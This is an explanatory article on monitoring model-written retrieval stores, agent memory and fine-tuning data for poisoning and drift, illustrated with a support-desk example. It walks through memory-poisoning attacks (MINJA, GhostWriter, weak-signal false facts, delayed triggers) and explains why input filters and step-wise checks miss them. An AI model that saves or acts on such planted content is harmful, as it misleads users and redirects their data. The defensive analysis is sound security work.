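# Monitoring Model-Generated Content in Retrieval Stores and Training Data for Poisoning and Distribution Shift

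## What is internally generated content, and where does it accumulate?

Internally generated content is text that an AI system's own language models write and that the system keeps, either to look up later or to train on. It includes summaries, answers, notes and model-written training examples. Much of it is useful because, for example, a summary is easier to search than the long email thread behind it. But later answers depend on the stored text, which may contain an attacker's material or stray from its sources with no attacker involved. Monitoring means checking the stored text for both problems. An input filter does not do this because it inspects only what users send.

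Suppose a software company runs a support desk with an AI assistant. A customer cannot log in after changing her password. After several messages, a staff member works out that an old session token is causing the problem and tells her how to clear it. The assistant writes a four-sentence summary of the closed ticket, which goes into a searchable store alongside the company's manuals. A month later, another customer has the same problem, and the assistant finds the summary and cites it. Staff rate that answer highly, so the company adds it to the training data for the assistant's next version.

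Barezi, Kabuo and Nerella (2026), in *Before the Ticket*, describe a real system at Purdue University's research computing centre that comes close. They had a language model reduce each of 15,268 support tickets to a user's question and its resolution. After filtering, they had 11,244 such pairs for training. They used the same pairs to train a small model further and as a collection for another model to search.

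### From stored text to answer

The company's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means it fetches relevant documents and gives them to the model together with the question. Before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each document into chunks, roughly a paragraph long. Barezi and colleagues cut 849 pages of user guides into 5,388 chunks of at most 900 characters. A small model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a vector (384 numbers long at Purdue) that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. The vectors go into an index built for fast search, and the indexed collection is the retrieval store.

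When a question arrives, the system embeds it with the same small model and looks for the chunks whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. The system keeps the $k$ best chunks and passes them to the model, which writes the answer. *DenialRAG* (2026) puts the whole procedure in one line:

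$$a = G(q, R_k(q, K)).$$

Here $q$ is the question, $K$ is the store, $R_k(q,K)$ is the set of $k$ passages the retriever selects, $G$ is the generating model and $a$ is its answer. Real systems add steps. The Purdue assistant, for example, takes 40 candidates from the embedding search and 40 from a keyword search, because embeddings can miss an exact command name. Another model then rescores them all, and the best six go to the answering model.

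The formula does not depend on who wrote a passage or whether it is true. If the summary of the login ticket wrongly attributes the problem to the browser's cache, its embedding is still close to that of the next customer's question.

### Write-back and agent memory

Write-back means saving a model's output to a store the system can later retrieve it from. In conventional RAG, the store holds only what people put there. The support company writes back every summary, and some researchers now recommend write-back as a way to improve the store.

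Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *WRITEBACK-RAG*, start from questions with known answers and run each one with and without retrieval. Where retrieval helped, they test the retrieved documents one at a time, keep those that contributed, and have a model fuse them into one short passage. The new passages go into a separate index, which the system searches alongside the original. Scores rose in all 48 combinations of method, benchmark and model they tried, by a modest 2.14 points on average. These were public benchmarks with labelled answers, which a support desk mostly lacks. Lu and colleagues warn that the model may write invented details into the store, where the system will retrieve them for later questions.

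*Bidirectional RAG* (Chinthala, 2025) compared three policies: writing back no answers, all answers, and only answers that pass checks on source support, citations and novelty.

| Policy | Documents added | Questions with a close match in the store | Citation accuracy (F1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing written back | 0 | 20.3% | 58.3% |
| Every answer | 500 | 70.5% | 16.8% |
| Checked answers only | 140 | 40.6% | 33.0% |

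The middle column of percentages measures only whether some stored text lies near the question, and a stored answer can be near the question and still be wrong. The column therefore doesn't show that write-back improves answers. Citation accuracy fell sharply under both write-back policies, and the checks recovered only part of the loss. Citation accuracy combines how many of an answer's citations are correct with how many of the correct ones it includes.

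Model-written text can also influence retrieval without appearing in an answer. In the customer-support system described in *Frustratingly Easy Agentic RAG via Portable Skills* (2026), a language model wrote a wiki of topic pages that is used to find the source articles. A script catches invented quotations by checking every supporting quotation word for word against its source article, but it does not catch a topic page that points to the wrong article.

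Agent memory is a less visible kind of write-back. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools, and its memory is the notes it saves in one session and reads in later ones. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as a loop of writing, managing and reading. *Agent Memory* (Omri, Gan et al., 2026) finds that some designs simply search past text, while in others a model extracts facts and merges them over time. The support assistant might note that a customer's office sits behind a proxy and that the standard network test can be skipped there. If the office later drops the proxy, the note stays until something removes it. If an attacker gets a sentence into such a note, it will also come back in later sessions.

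### Fine-tuning and synthetic data

Retrieval leaves the model as it was. Fine-tuning changes it. Engineers take a model that has already gone through its main training, show it examples of a prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, and adjust its weights $\theta$ (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

$p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to each token (a word or part of one) of the desired answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Lowering $L$ makes the desired answer more probable. The collection of examples is called the fine-tuning corpus. Too much training makes the model memorize particular examples. At Purdue, the loss on unseen tickets fell until the end of the second pass through the data and then rose, while the loss on the training tickets kept falling. Barezi and colleagues kept the version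 of the model from before the rise.

Synthetic data consists of examples that a model wrote. The model that writes them is the teacher, the model that trains on them is the student, and the two may be successive versions of the same system. Companies use synthetic data when they have too few real examples. *LLM-Friendly Knowledge Representation for Customer Support* (2025) gives this reason for using it to fine-tune small support models. Plenty of training text combines human and model work. At Purdue, for example, a person solved each ticket, but a language model extracted the resolution and then reworded it if it described something that only staff could do.

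Airbnb has used a process similar to the last step of the support example, in which good answers become training data. In *Agent-in-the-Loop*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed 40 support workers pairs of model-written replies in more than 5,000 cases and recorded which reply each worker preferred and whether the worker used it. They used a language model judge to filter out 34.5% of the examples before training the answering model, then put the retrained models back into the live RAG system. According to *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (2025), NVIDIA runs a similar loop with human feedback on an internal assistant for over 30,000 employees.

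A model can generate its own training data without people taking part in every round. *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), on a model that operates graphical interfaces, describes cycles in which the newest model generates records of its own work, which are filtered and used in the next round of training. According to the report, better models should produce better data, which should in turn improve the models. The same loop can also train later models on faults that the filter misses, and repeated training on a system's own output can reduce the variety of what it produces, an effect known as collapse.

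### Poisoning and distribution shift

A poisoned document is a stored text or training example that someone placed or altered to make a model later behave as they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the standard taxonomy of such attacks, classifies them partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and leaves out failures that no adversary caused.

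Distribution shift is a change in the statistical make-up of a collection compared with a reference set, a sample of trusted text. Distribution shift, including the gradual kind called drift, can happen without anyone intending it.

Poisoning can happen without a measurable shift. Suppose an attacker opens a ticket worded so that the assistant's summary tells customers to "verify" their accounts at a lookalike web address. The store holds 50,000 summaries, and the new one is ordinary in length, vocabulary and topic, so no average over the store changes noticeably. *DenialRAG* studies this kind of single-document attack.

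Support desks more often see shift without poisoning. For example, within a week of a software release, half the tickets may concern a new menu. At Purdue, Barezi and colleagues left out 19,714 older tickets because many of them dealt with retired hardware and with documentation that no longer exists. The system can also change the store by writing to it. In *Training a Knowledge Base*, Pan and Yu (2026) let a model-driven agent edit a document store. In preliminary runs, before they told it to be sparing, the agent made an already well-organised store five times larger through edits that each seemed an improvement on their own. A second model that answered questions from the store lost 17 points of F1, which here measures how closely its answers matched the correct ones.

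*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, suggests that the speed of a change can help distinguish drift from an attack, with slow change more likely to be drift and abrupt change more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess, but it can be wrong in both directions. The same guidance lists a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres as a cause of drift, and that change happens overnight. The software release in the support example is nearly as sudden. An attacker can also work slowly, for example by opening one ticket a week.

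### What deletion can undo

When the company discovers the bad summary, staff can delete it and rebuild the index so that the retriever no longer returns it. They also have to search for copies, because any answer that repeated the summary may have been stored too. Lu and colleagues keep model-written passages in a separate index partly so that an operator can inspect that index or roll it back without touching the original documents.

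Training data has to be cleaned before training because a bad example can't be deleted from a model's weights. Removing it from the fine-tuning corpus protects the next model trained on that corpus, but the current model keeps what it learned until the company retrains it or goes back to an earlier version. Many of Purdue's resolutions recorded something a staff member had done, such as raising a user's storage quota, and a model trained on them would generate answers claiming it had done the same. Even after a rewriting step, the first set of filter rules missed about 3% of such answers. A second pass for personal details found 4,557 that the first pass had missed, mostly usernames. Some names may remain, which is one reason the team has not released the fine-tuned model.

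Barezi and colleagues compared a fine-tuned model with retrieval over the same pairs on 400 held-out tickets. The fine-tuned model's answers were closer to the staff's resolutions, scoring 0.27 against 0.12 on BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. The test favored the fine-tuned model because the reference answers were the kind of text it had trained on, and ratings from one of the two models used as judges showed no difference in correctness. Still, a company that looked only at the BERTScore results would choose fine-tuning, which is harder to undo than retrieval.

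### Counting a detector's errors

Suppose the company's store holds 10,000 summaries, of which 50 are poisoned, and a detector goes through all of them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Clean | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean documents that the detector wrongly flags: 199 of 9,950, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of poisoned documents that it misses: 10 of 50, or 20%. (Usage varies. Chinthala looks at it from the side of acceptance, so that a "false positive" there is bad content that the check lets in.)

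The precision of an alarm is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 40 of 239, or about 17%. Five alarms in six are false, even though the detector passes 98% of clean summaries. Precision falls sharply as poison becomes rarer. With 5 poisoned summaries in the store and the same two error rates, the detector would catch 4 and raise about 200 false alarms, for a precision of 2%.

The attack success rate is the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. It can't be calculated from the table, only measured by asking the system those questions. Suppose the 50 poisoned summaries target ten questions, with five summaries for each, and the assistant gives the attacker's answer to eight of the ten. The attack success rate is 80%. The company then deletes the 40 summaries that the detector caught. If the remaining ten are spread one to a question,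 every targeted question still has a poisoned summary, and the rate may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

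## How does hostile material enter the model's own writing, and why do input filters miss it?

The poisoned summaries in the support company's store began as tickets. Suppose one ticket mentions in passing that the company has moved its password page to a new address. The summary may present this customer's claim as fact, stating that customers now reset their passwords at the new address. When the assistant retrieves the summary a month later, the wording doesn't show that the claim came from a customer.

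### From a stranger's claim to a stored fact

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, express this route in two equations. In the first session, the user gives the assistant an input $U$, which includes any attached document or web page. The memory $\mathcal{M}$ then grows by whatever the writing step $W$ selects:

$$\mathcal{M}' = \mathcal{M} \cup W(U, \mathcal{M}).$$

A later session follows the RAG formula, with a new input $U'$ as the question and the memory as the store:

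$$y = G(U', R(U', \mathcal{M}')).$$

The hostile document is part of $U$ but not of $U'$, so a filter that inspects the input to the second session receives only a harmless question. The filter could have caught the document only in the first session, before the model turned it into a note of its own. But the attack works only if the system saves the claim, retrieves it for a later question and acts on it. If each step happens 80% of the time, the attack works about half the time.

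Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* why the source of the claim is lost. A language model reads its whole context as one sequence of tokens, with no built-in boundary between instructions and data, and it cannot reliably identify the source of each sentence. Most agents then save whatever the model selects without checking it or keeping a reliable record of its source.

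They distinguish four ways in which text gets into an agent's memory:

- The outside text tells the agent to save something, and the agent complies.
- The developer's standing instructions tell the agent to save anything relevant, and the model judges what counts.
- The system condenses a long session into a summary when the context fills up or the session ends. A claim that appears several times is more likely to survive, because the model takes repetition as a sign of importance.
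- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure. This is the riskiest kind of entry because the agent will follow the steps, and some agents also revise their procedures after each run, counting every step that raised no error as confirmed.

Only the first way requires a command in the outside text. The support assistant already summarises every closed ticket, so an attacker only has to influence what the summary contains.

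### AgentPoison and MINJA

Early research on poisoned memory assumed an attacker with much more access. AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) places records directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base. Each record pairs a trigger with the output the attacker wants, so it takes effect when a later question contains the trigger. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) classes this as a strong assumption because the attacker must be able to insert or change memory entries, which few outsiders can do.

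Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed that requirement in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. Their attack, MINJA, needs only an ordinary user account on an agent whose users all share one memory. In their medical example, the attacker asks routine questions about one patient while falsely suggesting that the patient's data is now stored under another patient's number. The agent reasons from the false claim, and the system saves the question and the reasoning as an example. When a doctor later asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves the example, repeats its reasoning and fetches the other patient's record.

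Dong and colleagues tested MINJA on a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the faulty reasoning the attacker wanted in memory, and 76.8% of later questions about the target then got the attacker's result. The second rate ranged from 57.0% on one set of hospital records to 98.9% for the shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

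Sunil, Sinha and colleagues objected in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) that these conditions were idealised, because a working system would already hold many correct records. They repeated the attack on a medical agent, first with an empty memory and then with six earlier records, two of them correct answers about the targeted patient.

| Memory before the attack | Records retrieved per question | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
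| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six earlier records | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six earlier records | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six earlier records | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

(In the last two rows the attacker also sent four queries instead of two, which made no significant difference when Sunil and colleagues changed it alone.)

The criticism is partly fair. MINJA's tests did include harmless records. The medical agent started with four, and Dong and colleagues mixed the attacker's queries with 50 ordinary ones. But those 50 were unrelated to the targeted patient, so they competed only weakly with the poisoned records to be retrieved. When Sunil and colleagues added two records that competed directly, the attack rarely succeeded until the agent retrieved more records per question.

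Their test used only one pair of patients and ranked records by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another, whereas MINJA's main tests used embeddings. Other systems would probably also see a drop, but its size may differ. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success on one set of hospital records fell from 68.9% to 31.1%, although it stayed above 80% on the other two datasets they tried. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark covering five memory systems, inserted poison halfway through a series of sessions, after earlier ones had filled the memory, which generally weakened the attack but did not stop it.

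At the support desk, common questions are therefore harder to poison than rare ones. A false summary about password resets competes with hundreds of correct ones, but the attacker's ticket may be the only source on an obscure export format.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, consider both earlier attacks impractical against a personal assistant because the attacker needs access to the memory or the agent itself. For their attack, GhostWriter, the attacker only needs to be able to send an email. The agent monitors its user's inbox and stores what arrives, so a message claiming that a colleague has a new address can later redirect confidential mail. Across five agent designs and four models, the agents stored the poison about 98% of the time, and it took effect about 60% of the time. The high storage rate is not surprising, since agents with long-term memory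 tend to record every interaction.

### Entries that look like ordinary facts

Some hostile text is easy to recognise because it contains a command, which a filter can look for. For example, a web page might tell an assistant to store a preference its user never expressed. Dash and colleagues call this a strong signal. A weak-signal entry contains no command. It might be a sentence in a network guide that gives a web address where staff should re-enter their credentials. The agent saves the sentence because it looks like useful information.

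Dash and colleagues built 3,240 test cases of both kinds and ran them on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. They measured how often the agent saved the poison and how often saved poison affected a later session. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of attempts that succeeded from start to finish.

| What the attacker plants | Signal | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: saved and later had an effect | HERMES: saved | HERMES: saved and later had an effect |
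| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct command to save | Strong | 18.25% | 8.1% | 42.67% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | Strong | 67.89% | 9.4% | 76.00% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated until the session summary includes it | Strong | 45.10% | 5.1% | 85.17% | 59.5% |
| Plausible false fact | Weak | 8.33% | 0.5% | 64.50% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | Weak | 31.67% | 3.7% | 73.33% | 26.0% |
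| Harmful step in a saved procedure | Weak | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 36.0% |

Weak-signal entries succeeded less often than strong ones on both agents, so an attacker gives up some effectiveness to avoid notice. The size of that loss depends heavily on the agent. A plausible false fact almost never worked on OpenClaw but worked in more than a quarter of attempts on HERMES. HERMES saves more freely and loads its saved memory into every new session, while OpenClaw retrieves saved memory only when the agent runs a search.

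They then tried four detectors designed for prompt injection, which means hiding commands in text that a model will read. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model as a guard. It caught 84.44% of strong-signal attacks and 42.50% of weak-signal ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. That makes it a useful filter, but if one document in 200 were poisoned, as in the earlier example of the support company's store, about three in four of its alarms would be false.

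Training detectors on memory poisoning brought only limited improvement. After training, PIGuard, a smaller detector, caught 46.66% of weak-signal attacks, up from 18.34%, but its false positive rate rose from 0.33% to 5.33% and it caught slightly fewer strong-signal attacks. PromptArmor did not improve.

Dong and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked GPT-4o to screen queries for MINJA. Given an instruction that described the attack on the medical agent, GPT-4o caught 131 of 135 malicious queries on one set of hospital records, but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. Given a general instruction to flag anything risky, it caught 53 of the 135 shopping queries, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries on the hospital records. A filter works well when the defender can describe the attack in advance, which is hard to do for false statements of fact because they can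 be about anything.

Based on these results, Dash and colleagues argue for defending the write path, the steps between the model's decision to save something and its arrival in memory. A sentence about where to enter credentials looks normal as text, but suspicious when checked against what the agent may store and which addresses it may contact. The researchers recommend narrower rules on what an agent saves, records of where each entry came from, and monitoring of entries after the agent writes them.

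This argument is plausible, and the experiments show that input detectors miss many weak-signal entries. But Dash and colleagues did not build a check on the write path, so the experiments do not show whether one would catch those entries. The low rates on OpenClaw are some evidence for narrower saving rules, although the two agents also differ in other ways. All the tests used one model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the email, Slack and web browsing tests, the agent received the hostile text as a labelled block instead of fetching it with its own tools.

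Other work suggests that write-time checks have the same weakness as input filters. Gao (2026) reports in *MemPoison* that these checks admit records that look harmless but cause harm later, when the agent retrieves several of them together or when a trigger appears. A check that relies on a model's own judgement can also fail outright. In one run by Sunil and colleagues, Gemini-2.0-Flash gave 54 poisoned entries the highest possible trust score.

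### Poison that waits

A University of Regina researcher and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied what happens between the planting of a poisoned memory and its effect. Their study, which the Regina researcher describes in an article that Stuff reprinted from *The Conversation*, examined 2,614 simulated attack trajectories, each a sequence of steps by an agent with memory. The trajectories covered four kinds of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, delayed triggers and slow drift. Delayed-trigger and slow-drift attacks could pass evaluations that looked at each step separately, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. Some attacks also looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next before they took full effect, so an improvement between two checks did not prove that the agent was safe.

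All of these attacks were simulated, and the article doesn't report how often step-by-step checks missed them. It supports the claim that this kind of failure exists, but it can't be used to estimate how common the failure is.

The sleeper-memory experiments by Pulipaka and colleagues help explain why such poison goes unnoticed. The researchers planted false memories about a user's preferences and beliefs, then started new conversations with six models. When the conversation was on a related topic, the system retrieved the false memory 90% to 95% of the time, and a retrieved memory influenced the model's behaviour 42% of the time for GPT-5.4 and up to 85% for DeepSeek V4-Pro. On unrelated topics, the system retrieved the memory at most 8% of the time, and even when it was in the model's context, it influenced behaviour at most 6% of the time. A security team that tests the assistant with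 general questions after a suspected attack would therefore probably find nothing wrong.

Checking the content of stored entries can also miss the harmful one. *DriftGuard* (2026) gives the example of an agent that retrieves several memories while booking flights. One looks suspicious but is a decoy, while another looks normal but causes the agent to send the payment to an attacker. Content checks flag the decoy, but only neutralising the normal-looking memory changes what the agent does. Finding the harmful memory this way requires rerunning the whole task once for each retrieved memory, so an agent that retrieves ten memories per question would need ten full reruns every time.

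### What attackers have done so far

The attacks above were carried out in laboratories. The best evidence of real use is from Microsoft (2026), whose security researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, that tried to plant something in an assistant's memory. The prompts were usually attached to a web page button that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking the button opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

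Every case Microsoft found involved a real business promoting itself, rather than a hacker or scammer. The figures count all attempts, whether or not they worked. The prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Websites can add such buttons with free software, so the number of attempts is weak evidence of the skill behind them.

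All the prompts contained explicit instructions to remember something. These are strong signals, and Microsoft gives security teams queries that search links for such words. But a review that finds attacks by their wording will mostly find those with distinctive wording, so the lack of reported weak-signal poisoning in real systems is poor evidence that nobody is trying it. Dash and colleagues also cite reports by security researchers on Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, which suggest that deployed products are vulnerable but not that criminals are exploiting them on any scale.

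### Input filtering and internal monitoring compared

Many input filters inspect the documents an assistant opens as well as what users type, but they differ from internal monitoring in what they can examine and when.

| | Input filtering | Internal monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Object checked | User messages, and pages, emails or files that the model is about to read | Summaries, memories and training examples that the model wrote |
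| Moment | Before the model reads the text | When the system saves or retrieves an entry, or during later sweeps of the store |
| Assumed author | An outsider who may be hostile | The system's own model, which may be repeating an outsider |
| Signal | Commands, concealed text, wording typical of known attacks | Conflict with sources or other entries, changes in the collection, effects on later answers |
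| Persistence | Judges one input once; a missed attack ends with the session unless the system saves something | An entry can act in many sessions until somebody removes it |
| Remedy | Block the input or cut out the hostile part | Delete the entry and its copies, rebuild the index, and retrain if a model has learned from it |

The tools overlap, since a company can also run a prompt-injection detector on documents already in its store. The row on assumed authors shows an easily overlooked difference. Developers put filters where untrusted text comes in, so a summary by the company's own assistant may never pass through one, because it does not look untrusted.

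### How much the defences at the entrance stopped

Much of the hostile material in a model's own writing starts as external input, and stopping it there takes less work than cleaning up afterwards. To measure this risk, Pulipaka and colleagues created 700 pairs, each combining a benign document, such as a news article, legal filing or piece of code, with a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. An automated search then produced a hostile passage that would work across many documents and goals.

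They tested four defences that change only the model's instructions or how it receives the document. Plain hardening tells the model not to form memories from requests in outside content. Optimised hardening uses a program called GEPA to refine those instructions against attacks. Spotlighting puts markers around outside content and tells the model not to save anything between them. The fourth defence combines plain hardening with spotlighting.

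The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the model saved the false memory, for the 500 pairs that targeted its conversational behaviour. In cells with two numbers, the first is for the basic attack and the second for an adaptive attacker, whose search had access to the defended prompt format.

| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Spotlighting | Hardening and spotlighting |
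| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
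| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

No single defence did well on all six models. Three of the four stopped nearly every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but results on other models varied. Optimised hardening worked best on GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, yet the adaptive attacker got past it in 64.6% of attempts on Kimi K2.6. Spotlighting was effective on Kimi K2.6 but did little for GPT-5.4. A company that tests a defence on one model and then switches to another could lose most of its protection without noticing.

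In several cells the adaptive attack did worse than the basic one, so its search sometimes failed to find a better passage. The zeros show only that this attacker failed, and a more persistent one might succeed. Results for the 200 pairs that targeted an agent's actions were similar, with mostly lower rates. Against optimised hardening, for example, the adaptive attacker reached 37.5% on Kimi K2.6, 7.0% on GPT-5.5, 4.0% on DeepSeek V4-Pro, 1.0% on GPT-5.4 and 0% on the other two models.

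Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether the two kinds of hardening disrupted normal use, and found that models still saved things when users directly asked them to. That is the right test for a personal assistant, whose memories should come from its user. It is less reassuring for the support desk, where summaries are meant to record facts from customers' tickets. An instruction never to save anything from outside content would block those useful summaries along with the poison.

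A document scanner avoids this problem because it removes only the hostile passage. In the same study, a language model read each document before the assistant did and tried to find the passage and cut it out. The best scanner used Gemma-4-26B and reached a localisation score above 0.96. Probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations while it processes a document, also separated hostile documents from clean ones, with an AUROC above 0.95 after training on as few as 125 documents. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random hostile document above a random clean one. A company can use probes only on a model whose internals it can access.

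These strong results give a company that stores model-written text good reason to scan its models' inputs, but they apply only to attacks that contain a recognizable hostile passage. The hostile text in this study was an instruction pattern designed to make the model save a particular memory, which is a strong signal in Dash and colleagues' terms. The ticket about the new password page has no such pattern. It contains a false sentence among true ones, and a scanner would need the company's real address to identify which sentence to remove.

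## What goes wrong when a system reads its own output and nobody attacks it?

Even if no customer ever puts a false statement in a ticket, the support assistant loses some information each time it writes summaries from its earlier answers and later answers from those summaries. Common problems survive because hundreds of tickets mention them, but a rare one, such as trouble with an obscure export format, can vanish from the assistant's answers even if every summary was accurate.

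### Why rare content disappears

Suppose an item makes up a share $p$ of what a model produces, and the next round learns only from $n$ samples of that output. The probability that none of the samples contains the item is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

An item with a 1% probability is missing from a set of 100 samples with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. In a closed loop, where each round draws only from the previous round's output, a missing item cannot return. After a second round of 100 samples, the 1% item is gone in about 53% of loops.

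On average, sampling leaves the item's share unchanged, because the loops in which it grows balance those in which it falls to zero. An item whose share reaches zero can't return, so if the process runs long enough, each loop ends with a single item. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, state that an item's probability of being the survivor equals its starting share. The 1% item has a 1% chance of being the only item left and a 99% chance of disappearing.

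Real systems usually lose rare content faster than this, because developers often set a model to favour its most probable words, which removes unusual outputs before the next round can sample them. New material from outside can bring rare content back. For example, the export problem returns to the collection if another customer reports it.

### RAG collapse

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) tested whether retrieval alone, without retraining, causes a similar loss. They started from web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for 1,019 questions in January 2026. Most of the questions were entity questions, which compare named things, such as the best Twitch streamers. The others were editorial questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding, which have no single correct answer.

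In each round, a model answers the question ten times from its references. It then expands one or more of the answers into online articles, with instructions not to change the content, and these become references for later rounds. Druck and Smith call the articles self-authored because the same model wrote them from its own answers. They ran three simulations:

- In Replace All, new articles take the place of every reference after each round, for 10 rounds.
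- In Replace One, one article takes the place of one original reference per round, for 20 rounds. No originals remain by round 10.
- In Search, each new article joins a pool that still contains all the originals, and the system retrieves the ten most relevant chunks from the pool. This runs for 30 rounds.

An entity question counts as collapsed when all ten answers name exactly the same entities, and an editorial question does when a judge model finds that the two answers in every pair it checks say the same thing. By these definitions, 1,216 of the 1,528 runs (79.6%) ended in collapse.

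| Simulation | Model | Question type | Runs | Collapsed at start | Collapsed at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial | 57 | 29.8% | 91.2% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 3.0% | 88.1% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial | 57 | 21.1% | 94.7% |
| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | Entity | 60 | 3.3% | 80.0% |
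| Replace One | Gemini 3 Pro | Editorial | 45 | 6.7% | 68.9% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Entity | 60 | 1.7% | 91.7% |
| Replace One | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Editorial | 45 | 11.1% | 97.8% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Entity | 101 | 2.0% | 77.2% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | Editorial | 57 | 31.6% | 75.4% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | Entity | 742 | 7.0% | 73.9% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 | Editorial | 102 | 7.8% | 83.3% |

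Up to a third of the editorial questions, but few of the entity questions, had uniform answers before the loop began, so the final figures for editorial questions overstate the loop's effect. When Druck and Smith ran the process without adding any self-authored articles, they saw only the usual random variation between answers.

Search is the most realistic of the three and the closest to the support company's store, because nobody deletes the originals and a new article must compete with them for a place in the results. About 75% of the 1,002 Search runs still ended in collapse. In one of the larger Search experiments, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. Self-authored chunks also made up a larger share of what the retriever returned than of the pool. Druck and Smith suggest that an article written to answer a question may have an embedding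 unusually close to the question's.

After a single self-authored article entered the references, 22.8% of entity questions in Replace One had already collapsed, compared with 28.7% in Replace All, where every reference was self-authored by then.

As in the sampling example, chance partly determined what survived. After five rounds of Replace One on the Twitch question, every streamer appeared in either all ten answers or none, including one who started in half of them. Nine runs of that question ended with different sets of names. Even entities that appeared in all ten initial answers dropped out by the end about 7% to 10% of the time. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more entities were somewhat more resistant.

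No new human-written content arrived during any run, which is the main limit on these results. A support desk gets new tickets every day, so a real store would probably collapse more slowly, and might not collapse at all. Druck and Smith also ran most questions only once in each experiment because of cost. They did not show that any deployed system has collapsed, and they note that commercial products may already have protections. Both work for Graphite, whose prompt-tracking tool supplied some of the questions, so the company has a commercial interest in how AI systems choose what to cite.

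### Why the model cites its own articles

Druck and Smith examined citations in the second round of Replace One on entity questions, when one self-authored article competes with the remaining originals. The model cited self-authored articles 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for originals that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4% for human-written ones. AI authorship alone therefore made little difference. They report the same pattern in Search and on editorial questions.

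The self-authored articles may have been cited more because they were better references. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 score every reference on eight aspects of quality, and the self-authored ones scored higher on most. They then compared only references with top marks for relevance, organisation and answering the question directly. The gap in citation rates narrowed but remained large, at 38.2% for 75 self-authored articles and 13.3% for 118 originals. In a regression that included all eight scores, self-authorship added 26 percentage points to the citation rate, while being an AI-written original added nothing.

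Druck and Smith suggest that the model is biased towards its own work, but can't tell whether the bias is towards its style or its answer. Two other experiments make style look less likely.

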